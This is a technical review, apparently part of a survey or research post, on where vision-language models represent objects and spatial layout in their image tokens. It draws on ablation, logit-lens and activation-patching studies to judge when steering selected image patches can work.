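Suppose that k = 13 of N = 576 patches carry a signal s and the others carry none. The average over all patches keeps 13/576 of it, or 2.3%. The loss of length is harmless in itself, since a larger α restores it. What matters is what else enters the average. If each patch also has independent random noise of size σ, the ratios of signal to noise are

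all patches: (k/N)s ÷ (σ/√N) = ks/(σ√N)

object patches only: s ÷ (σ/√k) = s√k/σ

Averaging over only the k patches that show the object, instead of all N patches in the image, raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √(N/k). For an object that covers about 2.3% of the patches, this factor is about 6.7, so averaging over the whole image would need 44 times as many pictures to produce an equally clean vector. For a cat that covers 48 patches, the whole-image average keeps 8.3% of the signal, and the factor is 3.5.

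Noise in different patches is rarely independent. A dim room, for example, darkens all of them. Correlated noise makes dilution worse. If the noise in any two patches has a correlation of 0.1, the advantage of using only the object's patches rises from 6.7 to 34, because adding more patches still dilutes the signal but cancels much less noise.

Consistent differences in the background, such as lawns behind the dogs and sofas behind the cats, are a bigger problem because adding more pictures doesn't remove them. The 563 background patches outnumber the object's patches by 43 to 1, so a background difference only 1/43 as large per patch would contribute as much to the vector as the animal does. Matched pictures avoid this. If the picture of the blue banana differs from the original only in the banana, the background cancels, and averaging over the whole image only shortens the vector.

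All of this assumes that only the object's patches carry the signal. If other patches carry it too, leaving them out wastes information. For a 13-patch object with independent noise, averaging over the whole image gives a cleaner vector when the average background patch carries more than about 13% of the signal in an object patch.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* that information about the layout of objects extends well into the background image tokens, and that amplifying it across all the image tokens corrected spatial errors. The best positions for applying a vector about left and right may therefore differ from those for a vector about dogs.

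Dilution can also occur over the words of an answer. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) describes a common method for reducing hallucination, which subtracts activations computed without the image from those computed with it and averages the difference over all output steps. It warns that the image may influence only a few of those steps. If only 3 words in 30 depended on the image, the average would be a tenth of the difference at those words, and steering would apply that average to all 30.

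### What is in the picture, but not where

Adding the same αv to every image token leaves the difference between any two tokens unchanged:

(h_i + αv) − (h_j + αv) = h_i − h_j

The edit leaves the differences between the cat on the sofa and the cat on the rug exactly as they were. It can add evidence that the picture contains a dog, but it can't place the dog on the sofa.

Researchers call the missing information binding, meaning which features belong to the same object. A red square and a blue circle have the same list of features as a blue square and a red circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much binding information a trained probe could recover from vision encoders. The probe recovered less than half of it from the token that summarizes the whole image, and nearly all of it from the full set of patch tokens. A learned summary differs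 from an average over patches, but both use one vector to represent many positions. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) suggests why this loses so much. It reports that vision-language models use locations in the image as labels to track which features go together. Adding the same vector at every location supplies no such label.

Adding the same "dog" minus "cat" vector to every patch could still be partly selective. At a cat's patches, the vector cancels an existing "cat" component, which the wall's patches lack. Because later layers are nonlinear, they might turn the steered cat patches into a representation of a dog and suppress the change at the wall. That could separate the cats from the wall, but hardly one cat from another.

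Because of the causal mask, a question can affect the image tokens only if it comes before the image. A question placed afterward therefore can't help distinguish the two cats in those tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues compared each patch's activation with its activation when the model was given only the image. With the question first, the average cosine similarity was 0.86, and it fell to 0.62 in the most affected patches. With the question last, the average was 0.91, and they attribute the remaining difference to the system prompt before the image. Putting the question first might therefore let a steering method act only on patches whose activations the question has changed. But putting it first also lowered the model's score on NaturalBench, a test of visual questions, from 0.351 to 0.270.

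### The same α on image and text tokens

Image tokens usually have much larger norms (lengths) than text tokens. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured both at the entrance to the language model:

| Model | Image token, mean norm | Text token, mean norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
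| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

*LatentLens* (2026) also found larger norms for image tokens in all nine pairings of three language models with three vision encoders, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

The mismatch matters because these models normalize each activation, scaling it to a standard size, before an attention or feed-forward step reads it. What counts is how far steering turns the activation. In LLaVA-1.5, adding a vector of length 4 at right angles would turn an average text token by 75 degrees and an average image token by 6. With normalization, the first formula becomes approximately

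Δo ≈ α (Σ_{i∈S} a_i/r_i) W_OV v

where r_i is the size of the activation at position i. Norms also vary a lot within an image. In LLaVA-1.5 their standard deviation is 46, more than the mean, so one value of α can turn some patches sharply while barely moving others.

A vector computed from image tokens already has roughly their scale, so the mismatch mainly affects vectors that come from text or that researchers have rescaled. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), for example, scales its steering vectors to length 1 and then adds the same vector to every image token. Steering strengths would be easier to compare across studies if researchers reported the length of αv relative to that of the activation it changes, measured at the steered layer.

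Normalization also limits each token's contribution. Once αv is much longer than the original activation, the normalized result points almost entirely along v, and raising α has little further effect. So the 44-fold increase in strength needed to offset equal attention may not be achievable. If 13 patches receive 0.9% of a head's attention, they supply at most about 0.9% of the head's attention-weighted input, however strongly they are steered, unless steering also increases the attention they receive.

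Large norms make image tokens slow to change direction, because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. Li and colleagues found that image tokens changed direction more slowly from layer to layer than text tokens did, and that the difference was smaller in models with a smaller gap in norms between the two. Image tokens are therefore harder to turn by steering, but later layers should also take longer to turn them back.

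### Remaining assumptions and testable predictions

Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The score change δ therefore varies across the image, and steering may pull attention towards some regions more than others. Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their proof for brevity. Rotary encoding doesn't rotate the values, so the formula for Δo still holds when the attention weights are fixed.

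Later layers make the effect even harder to predict, because their attention heads can use the added vector again and their feed-forward networks can amplify or cancel it. Other image tokens also attend to the edited ones, so under a causal mask an edit to the cat can spread to patches on its right and in the rows below.

The arithmetic leads to several predictions that experiments can check:

- If the relevant heads concentrate on the object, steering its patches should keep much of the whole-image effect, and steering equally many patches elsewhere should do almost nothing. If attention is diffuse, both should have similarly weak effects.
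- Steering every image token should shift answers about other objects almost as much as answers about the target. Steering only the target's patches should shift them much less.
- Holding attention weights at their unsteered values should remove any part of a whole-image effect that comes from attending more to the picture. It should matter more than it did for refusal in text.
- For object concepts, a vector averaged over the object's patches should beat one averaged over the whole image when both turn the activations equally far. The advantage should shrink with matched pictures, and it may disappear for spatial layout.
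- An edit near the top of a picture should leak into more patches than the same edit near the bottom, but only in models that apply a causal mask to the image.
- In a model that sends most visual information through one token, steering that token should have a strong effect. It should also be hard to confine to one object, because attention can no longer separate the objects by position.

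## Removing and decoding image tokens to find where an object is represented

How well an edit to a few patches can work depends on how much information about the object those patches hold. Researchers have studied this with ablation and the logit lens. In the models tested so far, most of the information needed to name an object is in the patches that show it and a narrow border around them.

### Removing an object's own tokens

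Neo and colleagues ran their main test on LLaVA-1.5 and a related model, LLaVA-Phi. They selected simple images from COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects, in which one object appeared only once and covered about 2 to 4% of the picture. Then they hid that object under noise and kept only the images where the model named the object before it was hidden but not after. This excluded images where the model could guess the object from its surroundings, such as a pillow from a bed, and left 4,318 images.

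In the ablation, Neo and colleagues replaced selected tokens with an average image token after the encoder, at the entrance to the language model. If the encoder had moved the object's identity to distant patches, the model would still have named the object. The noise test doesn't settle where the information sits, because it adds noise to the picture before the encoder mixes the patches.

They checked this in three ways. They asked for a description and looked for the object's name, they asked whether the object was in the image, and for 100 hand-picked images they asked questions such as "What is on the bed?", with the answer already begun as "It is a". The table gives the percentage of correct identifications that LLaVA-1.5 lost. (The paper's caption reads as if lower numbers meant more damage, but the columns are labelled as decreases.)

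| Tokens replaced | Number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 on average | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 33.4 on average | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two rings | 60 on average | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| High-norm "register" tokens | 3.1 on average | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Highest-gradient tokens | 10 | 21% | 3% | 7% |
| Highest-gradient tokens | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
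| Highest-gradient tokens | 100 | 77% | 51% | 84% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random tokens | 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |

The gradient baseline is much harder to beat than the random one. It uses integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to the answer "Yes", and removes the tokens with the highest scores. Even so, removing 40 of these tokens did less damage than removing the 33 tokens on and around the object. Removing about 100 of them did similar damage.

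The percentages seem to come from far fewer than 4,318 images. In the first two result columns, every figure for object, register and gradient tokens is a multiple of 1/39, and the open-question figures are multiples of 1/90. The 33% and 72% for descriptions would then be 13 and 28 images out of 39. The LLaVA-Phi evidence is firmer because its yes-or-no figures are all multiples of 1/488, which suggests a larger sample. Replacing the object tokens and one ring of tokens around them in LLaVA-Phi removed 86% of correct answers, compared with 27% for replacing 40 high-gradient tokens and none for replacing 40 random tokens.

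Removing a ring of about 21 neighbouring tokens along with the object's own tokens more than doubled the loss in LLaVA-1.5, probably because the encoder spreads information about the object into nearby patches. Neo and colleagues didn't remove the ring alone, so another possibility is that the neighbours matter only once the object's own tokens are gone. For the cat on the sofa, adding one ring expands S from 48 patches to 80. The extra patches mostly show the sofa, so including them may make the edit stronger but less targeted.

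Information is also redundant within the object's region. Removing 250 random tokens removes an average of five or six of the object's 13 tokens, yet this never changed a "Yes" to a "No" in LLaVA-1.5 and did so in under 2% of cases in LLaVA-Phi. A steering vector applied to one or two of a cat's patches would therefore have to outweigh many others that still represent a cat.

The yes-or-no question was the least sensitive of the three tests, perhaps because it names the object. The length of the answer is a less likely cause. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) removed all image tokens after a chosen layer and found that captions suffered much more than single-token answers. But Neo and colleagues also scored only one token for the open questions, and those were the most sensitive. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language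 Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) avoided yes-or-no questions in their main test to reduce false reports of objects. Such false reports could also make steering look too successful if the only check is "Is there a dog in this image?"

### Register tokens and empty patches

A few tokens that summarized the whole image would be an attractive place to steer, and register tokens are the obvious candidates. These are patches that the vision encoder gives unusually large vectors. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), they appear in uniform areas such as plain background and capture information about the whole image. Removing them reduced LLaVA-1.5's correct descriptions by only 5%, which would be two images. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the test on three models, none lost more than 0.4 percentage points in naming objects.

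Researchers disagree about what these tokens contain. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) found that they hold little local detail but are better than normal tokens for classifying an image, at least in plain vision transformers. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP's high-norm tokens across 1,000 images and found them almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) argues that this similarity is misleading and that register tokens in another encoder, DINOv2, do depend on the image.

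High-norm encoder tokens matter for steering only if the language model uses them. When Fan and colleagues removed these tokens from LLaVA-1.5's input, its average score over several benchmarks went from 52.7 to 52.8. A classifier may be able to extract information from these tokens that LLaVA's language model does not need.

Many ordinary patches are dispensable too. Fan and colleagues call about 30% of the image tokens "dead" because these tokens are much the same in every image and receive less than 8% of the text's attention to the image. Removing them raised the average score to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. So when an experimenter adds a vector to all 576 tokens, roughly 170 of them receive little attention from the text.

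### Decoding patches into words

Neo and colleagues also applied the logit lens to 170 images with larger objects, each about half as wide and a third as high as the picture. In the best layer for each image, 23.7% of the object's patches decoded to the object's name. That layer was late, on average 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B the share was 6.5%.

Picking the best layer for each image inflates these figures, but counting only the object's name as a match lowers them. A patch that doesn't decode to the name may still represent a part of the object, its colour or a more specific description of it. For example, in a picture of a person in a patterned sweater, some patches decoded to "diam" and "cross", apparently for the pattern.

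The low figures also reflect the decoding method. *LatentLens* compares image tokens with the activations of words in about three million captions, instead of with the vocabulary's output vectors. Across 15 models, a language model acting as judge found at least one relevant description for 68% of image tokens with this method, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Of the relevant words, 65% named something visible in the patch or right next to it, 19% were more abstract, and 16% named something elsewhere in the image. An image token can therefore carry information about an object outside its own patch.

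Neo and colleagues found one case where content decoded from image tokens seemed not to affect the answer. In a picture of apples, some background patches decoded to number words, possibly a count of the apples. Ablating those tokens left the description unchanged, and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens, so the language model probably produced them itself. Steering those patches to change the count would have had no effect, even though they decoded to numbers.

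Models can also fail to use relevant evidence in their image tokens. Veikherman and colleagues trained classifiers on decoded image tokens and applied them to cases where a model gave the wrong answer about an object's colour, material or shape. They estimate that the image tokens held the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's, with more cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. In such cases, the representation at the object's patches is already good enough, and strengthening it may help less than getting the model to use it when processing the text.

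Even so, decoding could help choose S, because the patches that decode to "cat" roughly outline the cat. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) sharpened such maps by finetuning models so that an object's patches decode to its name. On RefCOCO, which tests how well a model outlines an object described in words, Qwen2.5-VL's overlap score was 71.2 with this method, compared with 65.1 with ordinary finetuning. They write that the maps often work poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, but that model scored 63.2 on this test before finetuning, above LLaVA-1.5's 59.4. They didn't test whether their finetuning makes steering those patches more precise.

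### Newer models and other tasks

Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the removal test on 2,248 objects in 1,720 images. They filled the object's place with realistic background, instead of adding noise, to find the cases where the models relied on the object. They then asked each model to list the objects in the picture. The table gives the percentage of lists that included the right object.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
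|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Object without its outer layer of tokens | 55.3 | 65.5 | 81.9 |
| Object | 19.4 | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 11.3 | 15.1 | 23.7 |
| Highest-gradient tokens, comparable number | 44.0 | 49.2 | 71.0 |
| Random tokens, comparable number | 56.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 |

The pattern matches the earlier one, with a much larger sample and a more recent model. Removing the object alone had a larger effect here, perhaps because the researchers counted every token that overlapped the object by at least one pixel. More surprisingly, the second row shows that the models named the object nearly as often as before when its middle was blanked and its outer layer was left. The patches along the edge, which show part of the object and part of the background, are enough to identify it. If these patches are left out of S to protect the sofa, the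 model could therefore still recognize the cat.

The order of the image tokens also hardly affects how well the models name objects. Shuffling all the image tokens changed naming scores by between −2.1 and +4.3 points. But the same shuffle cut InternVL3.5's score for giving an object's bounding box from 72.6 to 4.7, and LLaVA-1.5 13B's from 47.0 to 0.3. This fits the expectation that adding a "dog" direction at every patch can make a model report a dog but can't place the dog at a chosen location, such as on the sofa.

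Spatial relations depend even less on the object's own tokens. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 614 photographs of two objects and asked for the spatial relation between them, with four possible answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the first object's tokens cut the score for locating it from 84.5 to 19.6, but the score for the relation only fell from 96.1 to 94.8. Also replacing a ring of neighbouring tokens lowered the relation score to 89.7, compared with 94.5 for equally many random tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 24.8% of the relations right before any tokens were replaced, which is chance level, so its results don't show how it represents relations.

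Liu and colleagues conclude that relations need only a coarse layout, which is plausible, but replacing one object at a time is a weak test of it. If the remaining mug is on the right of the picture, the model can infer that the missing plate was on the left, and the blank area may itself show where it was. The background tokens may also encode layout, as Cui and colleagues found. In either case, the region to edit when changing a cat into a dog may be the wrong one to edit when moving the cat from the left of a lamp to the right.

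*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) starts from a word in the model's answer and traces it back to image patches, rather than starting from an object's outline. The team trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward network's output from its input, for every layer of Gemma 3-4B. Nouns and adjectives in captions traced back to small image regions, and blanking the ten highest-scoring patches made the word less likely. As a control, the team attached pictures to questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Here the highest-scoring patches had no visible connection to the answer, and blanking them changed almost nothing. The evidence is mostly worked examples, so it supports the view that objects are represented in particular image regions but doesn't show how often this holds.

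These results indicate that an object's identity is spread over dozens of positions in one part of the image rather than over the whole image, with enough repetition that no single patch is essential. For small objects in simple photographs, the need to change hundreds of tokens is therefore unlikely to explain imprecise steering. A crowded room, where the borders of neighbouring objects overlap, would be a harder test.

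### Why a necessary region may not be the best place to steer

Removing an object's tokens from one place may have little effect if other tokens also represent the object. InternVL3.5 receives each picture twice, as a small overview and as detailed tiles. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that removing the object from only one of these lowered the score for naming it by 6.6 to 9.5 points, while removing it from both lowered the score by 50.1. The combined loss is about three times the sum of the separate losses, as one would expect if either view were usually enough to name the object, although the researchers describe the views as complementary rather than redundant. An experimenter who tested only the overview could therefore conclude that the object's patches there hardly matter, and steering only the overview would leave the object intact in the tiles.

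The language model also copies information about the object to other positions. When Neo and colleagues blocked the last text position from attending to the object's tokens and the ring around them in every layer, LLaVA-1.5 still kept 67% of its correct answers to the open questions. It kept only 13% when they replaced the same tokens at the input. Much of the information evidently reaches the answer through other positions, such as the words of the question. Editing the cat's patches after this copying is less effective because the edit doesn't change the information already copied.

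A large loss can also overstate a region's importance if the replacement itself disrupts the model's processing. Using an average token limits this risk, but a solid block of identical tokens is unlike any photograph, and averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector than is typical. Replacing random tokens is only a partial control, because they are scattered across the image. The two-object photographs provide a better control. When Liu and colleagues blanked one object in Qwen2.5-VL, the score for locating the other changed by about 0.3 points or less, which suggests that a compact blank area does little general harm, at least in that model.

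Even a clean removal result shows only that the model needs the region. Removing the tokens for a cat on a sofa might make the model describe an empty sofa, but steering also requires knowing which direction would turn the cat into a dog and how strong the edit should be. Fact editing in text models has shown that the most important site isn't always the easiest to control.

One experiment by Schaumlöffel and colleagues comes closer to control because it adds content instead of deleting it. They copied random tokens from inside an object into the patches around it, and the models drew a correspondingly larger box, treating the copied tokens as part of the object. But those tokens came from the same picture, whereas a steering vector has to turn a cat's tokens into a convincing dog by adding a single direction to all of them.

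## Swapping activations to find which positions decide the answer

Activation patching is closer to steering than removal is, because it replaces the original activations with others. For example, researchers can copy activations from a run on a picture of a dog into a run on a picture of a cat. If the model then answers "dog", the swapped positions can control the answer at that layer. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the positions may be right and the layer wrong.

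### Blue bananas

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues showed nine models pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. They then ran each model on a picture of the same object in its usual colour and copied the activations at one layer into the run on the wrongly coloured one. The table gives the percentage of 100 pairs in which the answer changed from the unusual colour to the usual one.

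| Model | All positions | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| InternVL2 8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2 26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |

Copying the activation at the final token alone changed 0 to 1% of answers in this way. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that vision-language models spread visual information over many image tokens, whereas text models concentrate information at one position. They therefore steer every position in their trials.

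The "all positions" column is less informative than it looks. The question is the same in both runs, so once every position holds activations from the yellow banana, the layers above repeat the computation for the yellow banana. The first word of the answer must then be the one the model gives for that picture, whichever layer the experimenter chose. The 60 to 84% therefore reflects how often a model calls the blue banana blue and the yellow one yellow. The paper also stresses that none of the 900 swaps changed an answer from the usual colour to the altered one, but this is expected because all the copied activations came from pictures in the usual colours.

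In seven of the nine models, swapping only the image-token activations kept 97 to 101% of the full effect, so nearly all the usable colour information was still at the image positions at the chosen layer. Qwen2-VL 7B kept 70% and InternVL2 8B kept 81%. The paper attributes this to architecture and notes that the larger versions of both models kept 100%. But the depth of the swap probably differed too. The researchers chose the layer by finding where the colour in the picture overtakes the usual colour at the final token. This happens 71% and 66% of the way through the two smaller models, and 57% and 37% of the way through the larger ones. With a later swap, colour information has more layers in which to move to the text positions beforehand. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since LLaVA-OneVision kept 99% with an overtaking point at 60%.

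### Why the final-token swaps failed

The final-token result shows that the banana's colour had not yet reached the final token, but not how many image tokens held the colour. A final-token swap at the same layer would fail just as completely if a single image token held all of it, and the experiment never swapped image tokens one at a time or in small groups.

The comparison with text models is also uneven. The paper cites Meng and colleagues for patching the final token, but their early site was the last token of the subject's name. In a picture, the group of patches showing the banana corresponds to that name.

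Whether a final-token swap works depends on the layer. In the last layer, from which the model predicts the next word, it can't fail, so the real question is how early it starts to work. The paper names the patched layer for three models, and in all three it comes before the average overtaking point:

| Model | Layers in total | Patched layer | Average overtaking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32 | 12 | 13.5 |
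| InternVL2 8B | 32 | 19 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 28 | 18 | 19.8 |

At these layers the final token typically did not favour "blue" yet, so replacing it had little to remove.

Cui and colleagues replaced the final token's activation at each layer with the one from a second run. Their pictures show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the prompt asks for the colour of the square on one side of the middle one. The second run used a picture with other colours and asked about a different side, so the researchers could tell what the copied vector contained. In Qwen2-VL 7B, swaps in layers 0 to 19 did not change the answer. After swaps in layers 20 to 22, the model looked at the side asked about in the second run but named the colour of that square in the original picture. From layer 23 on, it named the colour of that square in the second picture. The final token therefore receives information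 about which square to look at before it receives the colour. The same stages appeared in four other models at their own late layers, such as layers 22 to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL 8B.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found no effect when they patched Qwen2-VL 7B at layer 18. Cui and colleagues also found no effect in a range that includes that layer, so the two results agree. The dispute over final-token patching is mostly about how to interpret a failure at one layer. For about three layers in the middle stage, a steering edit to one position might redirect the answer to another object in the picture without changing how the model represents either object.

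In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) got final-token swaps to work on the same collection of recoloured objects. They kept the picture fixed and varied the question, asking, for example, either what colour the strawberry in the picture is or what colour strawberries usually are. Copying the final token's activation from one run into the other changed answers in all five models they tested. Most of the effect built up over 7 to 16 layers, starting 52 to 76% of the way through the network.

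A small group of attention heads, 2.5 to 4.8% of the total, had most of the influence on this choice. Zeroing the output of the heads that promoted the copied answer changed 68 to 96% of answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers about the picture. Swapping questions tests how a model switches between relying on the picture and relying on its memory, not where it stores the strawberry's colour. When Lietzow and colleagues instead selected heads by varying the picture and holding the question fixed, zeroing them changed between 1.8 and 40.6% of answers about the picture. The final token therefore looks like a good place to make a model rely on the picture or on its memory, but the evidence for changing a particular object there is much weaker.

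### How few image tokens are enough

Testing whether visual information is spread over many image tokens requires swapping activations at different numbers of them. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded a photograph until the model failed a multiple-choice question it had previously answered correctly. They then copied activations from the clean photograph back in, a few tokens at a time, starting with the tokens that a gradient-based estimate ranked as most helpful for the model's original answer. They measured how many tokens they had to copy to recover half as many answers as copying all of them did.

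In the vision encoders of four models, the 12 to 23 top-ranked tokens were enough, compared with 89 to 200 tokens in random order. At the projector, LLaVA-1.5 needed about 11 of its 576 tokens. Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5, which merge neighbouring patches before the language model, needed about four of their typical 132 and 256 tokens, respectively. The top-ranked tokens had little overlap with the high-norm ones, so high-norm tokens don't explain the result.

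These numbers are far lower than the phrase "spread across many image tokens" suggests, but they are a best case. The researchers ranked the tokens separately for each question, using the clean photograph, so the method identifies the most useful tokens after the fact. A blurred photograph also still contains part of the answer, so the copied tokens may only have to add to that evidence, rather than override patches that clearly show something else. The ranking considered each token's effect but not its location, so it doesn't show whether the most useful tokens lie on the object.

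In LLaVA-1.5, swapping about 127 randomly chosen tokens, just over a fifth of the picture, recovered half of the effect. The information is therefore concentrated enough for a dozen well-chosen tokens to restore many answers, but it is also repeated across the image, so a random fifth of the tokens can do the same.

### Object order in the background

Information about where objects are is distributed differently from information about what they are. Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the image tokens showing the squares to predict whether a square was first, second or third in its row or column. The probes were almost perfect on new pictures, and their predictions for the blank background also followed a pattern. In a horizontal row, for example, they gave the same prediction for the left square and the background tokens above and below it, which together formed a vertical strip.

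To check whether the model uses the strips, the researchers moved tokens from one picture to another. Suppose the first picture shows a red, a green and a blue square from left to right, and the second has red and blue exchanged. The researchers put the red square's tokens from the right side of the second picture on the left side of the first, and moved the blue square's tokens the opposite way. Each place still showed the same colour, but the red tokens on the left now carried the order information of a square on the right. If the model relies on that information, it should answer "blue" when asked for the colour to the left of green.

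Swapping the whole strips reliably changed the answer, both at the input to the language model and up to about layer 24 in Qwen2-VL 7B, but swapping only the tokens that showed the squares did not reliably change it at any layer. This fits the removal experiment in which blanking one object's tokens hardly affected judgments about spatial relations.

The two swaps differ a lot in size, though. In Qwen2-VL, the picture is a grid of 12 by 12 tokens, each square covers 2 by 2 tokens, and each strip is 4 tokens wide. Swapping only the squares replaces 8 of the 144 tokens, while swapping the strips replaces 96 if they run the full height of the picture. The experiment shows that the squares alone aren't enough, but swaps of intermediate size would be needed to show how much of the background the model needs.

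Part of the strip pattern comes from how encoders mark position. Gemma 3's encoder adds a position code to every patch at the start, and its strips are present before any attention layer. There, the probes gave the right label an average probability of 0.90 on background tokens in the square's column and 0.20 elsewhere. In Qwen2-VL, which handles position inside attention, the strips formed over the first five to ten encoder layers. A strip might therefore mean only "left side of the picture" and not "left of the other squares". To separate the two, Cui and colleagues shifted the row so that the same spot held the rightmost square in one picture and the leftmost in another. Probes trained on both layouts could tell these cases apart, but probes trained on one layout failed on the other. Swapping activations suggested that the models use both a square's position in the picture and its position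 relative to the other squares.

The language model can also work out the order by itself. The researchers removed the encoder's order information by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy fell from 100% to between 43% and 62%, depending on the type of object, still above the 33% expected by chance. Swapping only the squares' tokens now changed answers, in layers 11 to 20. Pixtral, another of the five models, seems to rely mostly on this second mechanism even with normal pictures, since swapping strips had an effect only in layers 8 to 17.

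Cui and colleagues then used the order information to correct the models' mistakes about left and right, or above and below, in COCO photographs. They added a multiple of the probes' directions, such as the one for "left", to every image token. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL 2B's errors and 40.2% of Gemma 3-4B's. Adding random directions instead corrected 13.1% and 9.6%.

These figures use the best strength for each question, which requires knowing the right answer. With one strength for all questions, the rates were 42.6% and 26.8%. When the researchers chose the strength using some of the errors and tested it on the rest, it corrected 18 of 52 for Qwen2-VL and 15 of 62 for Gemma. The edit also makes some correct answers wrong. When they reran every question at a strength of 6, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because it lost 18.5%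 of its correct answers. Scores on seven tests unrelated to spatial relations fell by up to 5 points.

Cui and colleagues call the method amplification, but like any whole-image steering, it leaves the differences between image tokens unchanged. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model attending more closely to the image. The comparison with random directions rules this out only if those directions shift attention equally.

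### Two routes from the image to the answer

An edit to the image tokens works only while the answer still depends on them. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, studied two routes by which visual information reaches the final token. On the direct route, it passes straight from the image tokens to the final token. On the text route, it passes first to the words of the question and from there to the final token.

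To find which route a model normally uses, they ran it on two pictures with the same question and copied the activations of the question's words from the second run into the first, in every layer. The image tokens then held information from the first picture and the question's words held information from the second, so the answer showed which the model used. In a separate experiment, they blocked attention along each route. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL 4B, and its last two columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

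| Task | Pictures | Answers that followed the words | Final token blocked from image | Question's words blocked from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Drawn shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming an object | Photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation of two objects | Drawn shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relation of two objects | Photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Location in the picture | Drawn shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
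| Location in the picture | Photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

For naming, swapping the image tokens changed the answer through most of the network. For relations, the information moved to the question's words in the middle layers, after which swapping the image tokens had no effect. Information about locations took either the image route or this text route, perhaps because in a photograph the model first has to find the right object among others. The preferred routes were the same in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested a more specific site, swapping the activation at the word that names an object between a picture and its mirrored version. Salazar and colleagues cite it as support for the text route.

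Salazar and colleagues left special tokens, such as the markers around the user's turn, out of every swap, so some information that seems to travel directly may pass through these tokens.

The columns on blocked attention show that blocking the direct route did no harm, even though the first column shows that naming normally uses it. This is because the question's words also contain the object's identity, and the model falls back on them. When the researchers replaced the photograph with noise but kept the words' activations from the real photograph, Qwen3-VL 4B still named 82% of the objects. Attention knockout can thus show that a model can do without a route it normally uses. But a model can't always fall back on another route. In LLaVA-1.5, blocking the question's words from the image cut the naming of drawn shapes by 75.5 points, to the level the model reached with no image at all, even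 though the direct route was open.

The naming result is encouraging for the cat on the sofa. The question's word tokens may still encode "cat", but when they conflict with the image tokens, the model's answer matches the image tokens.

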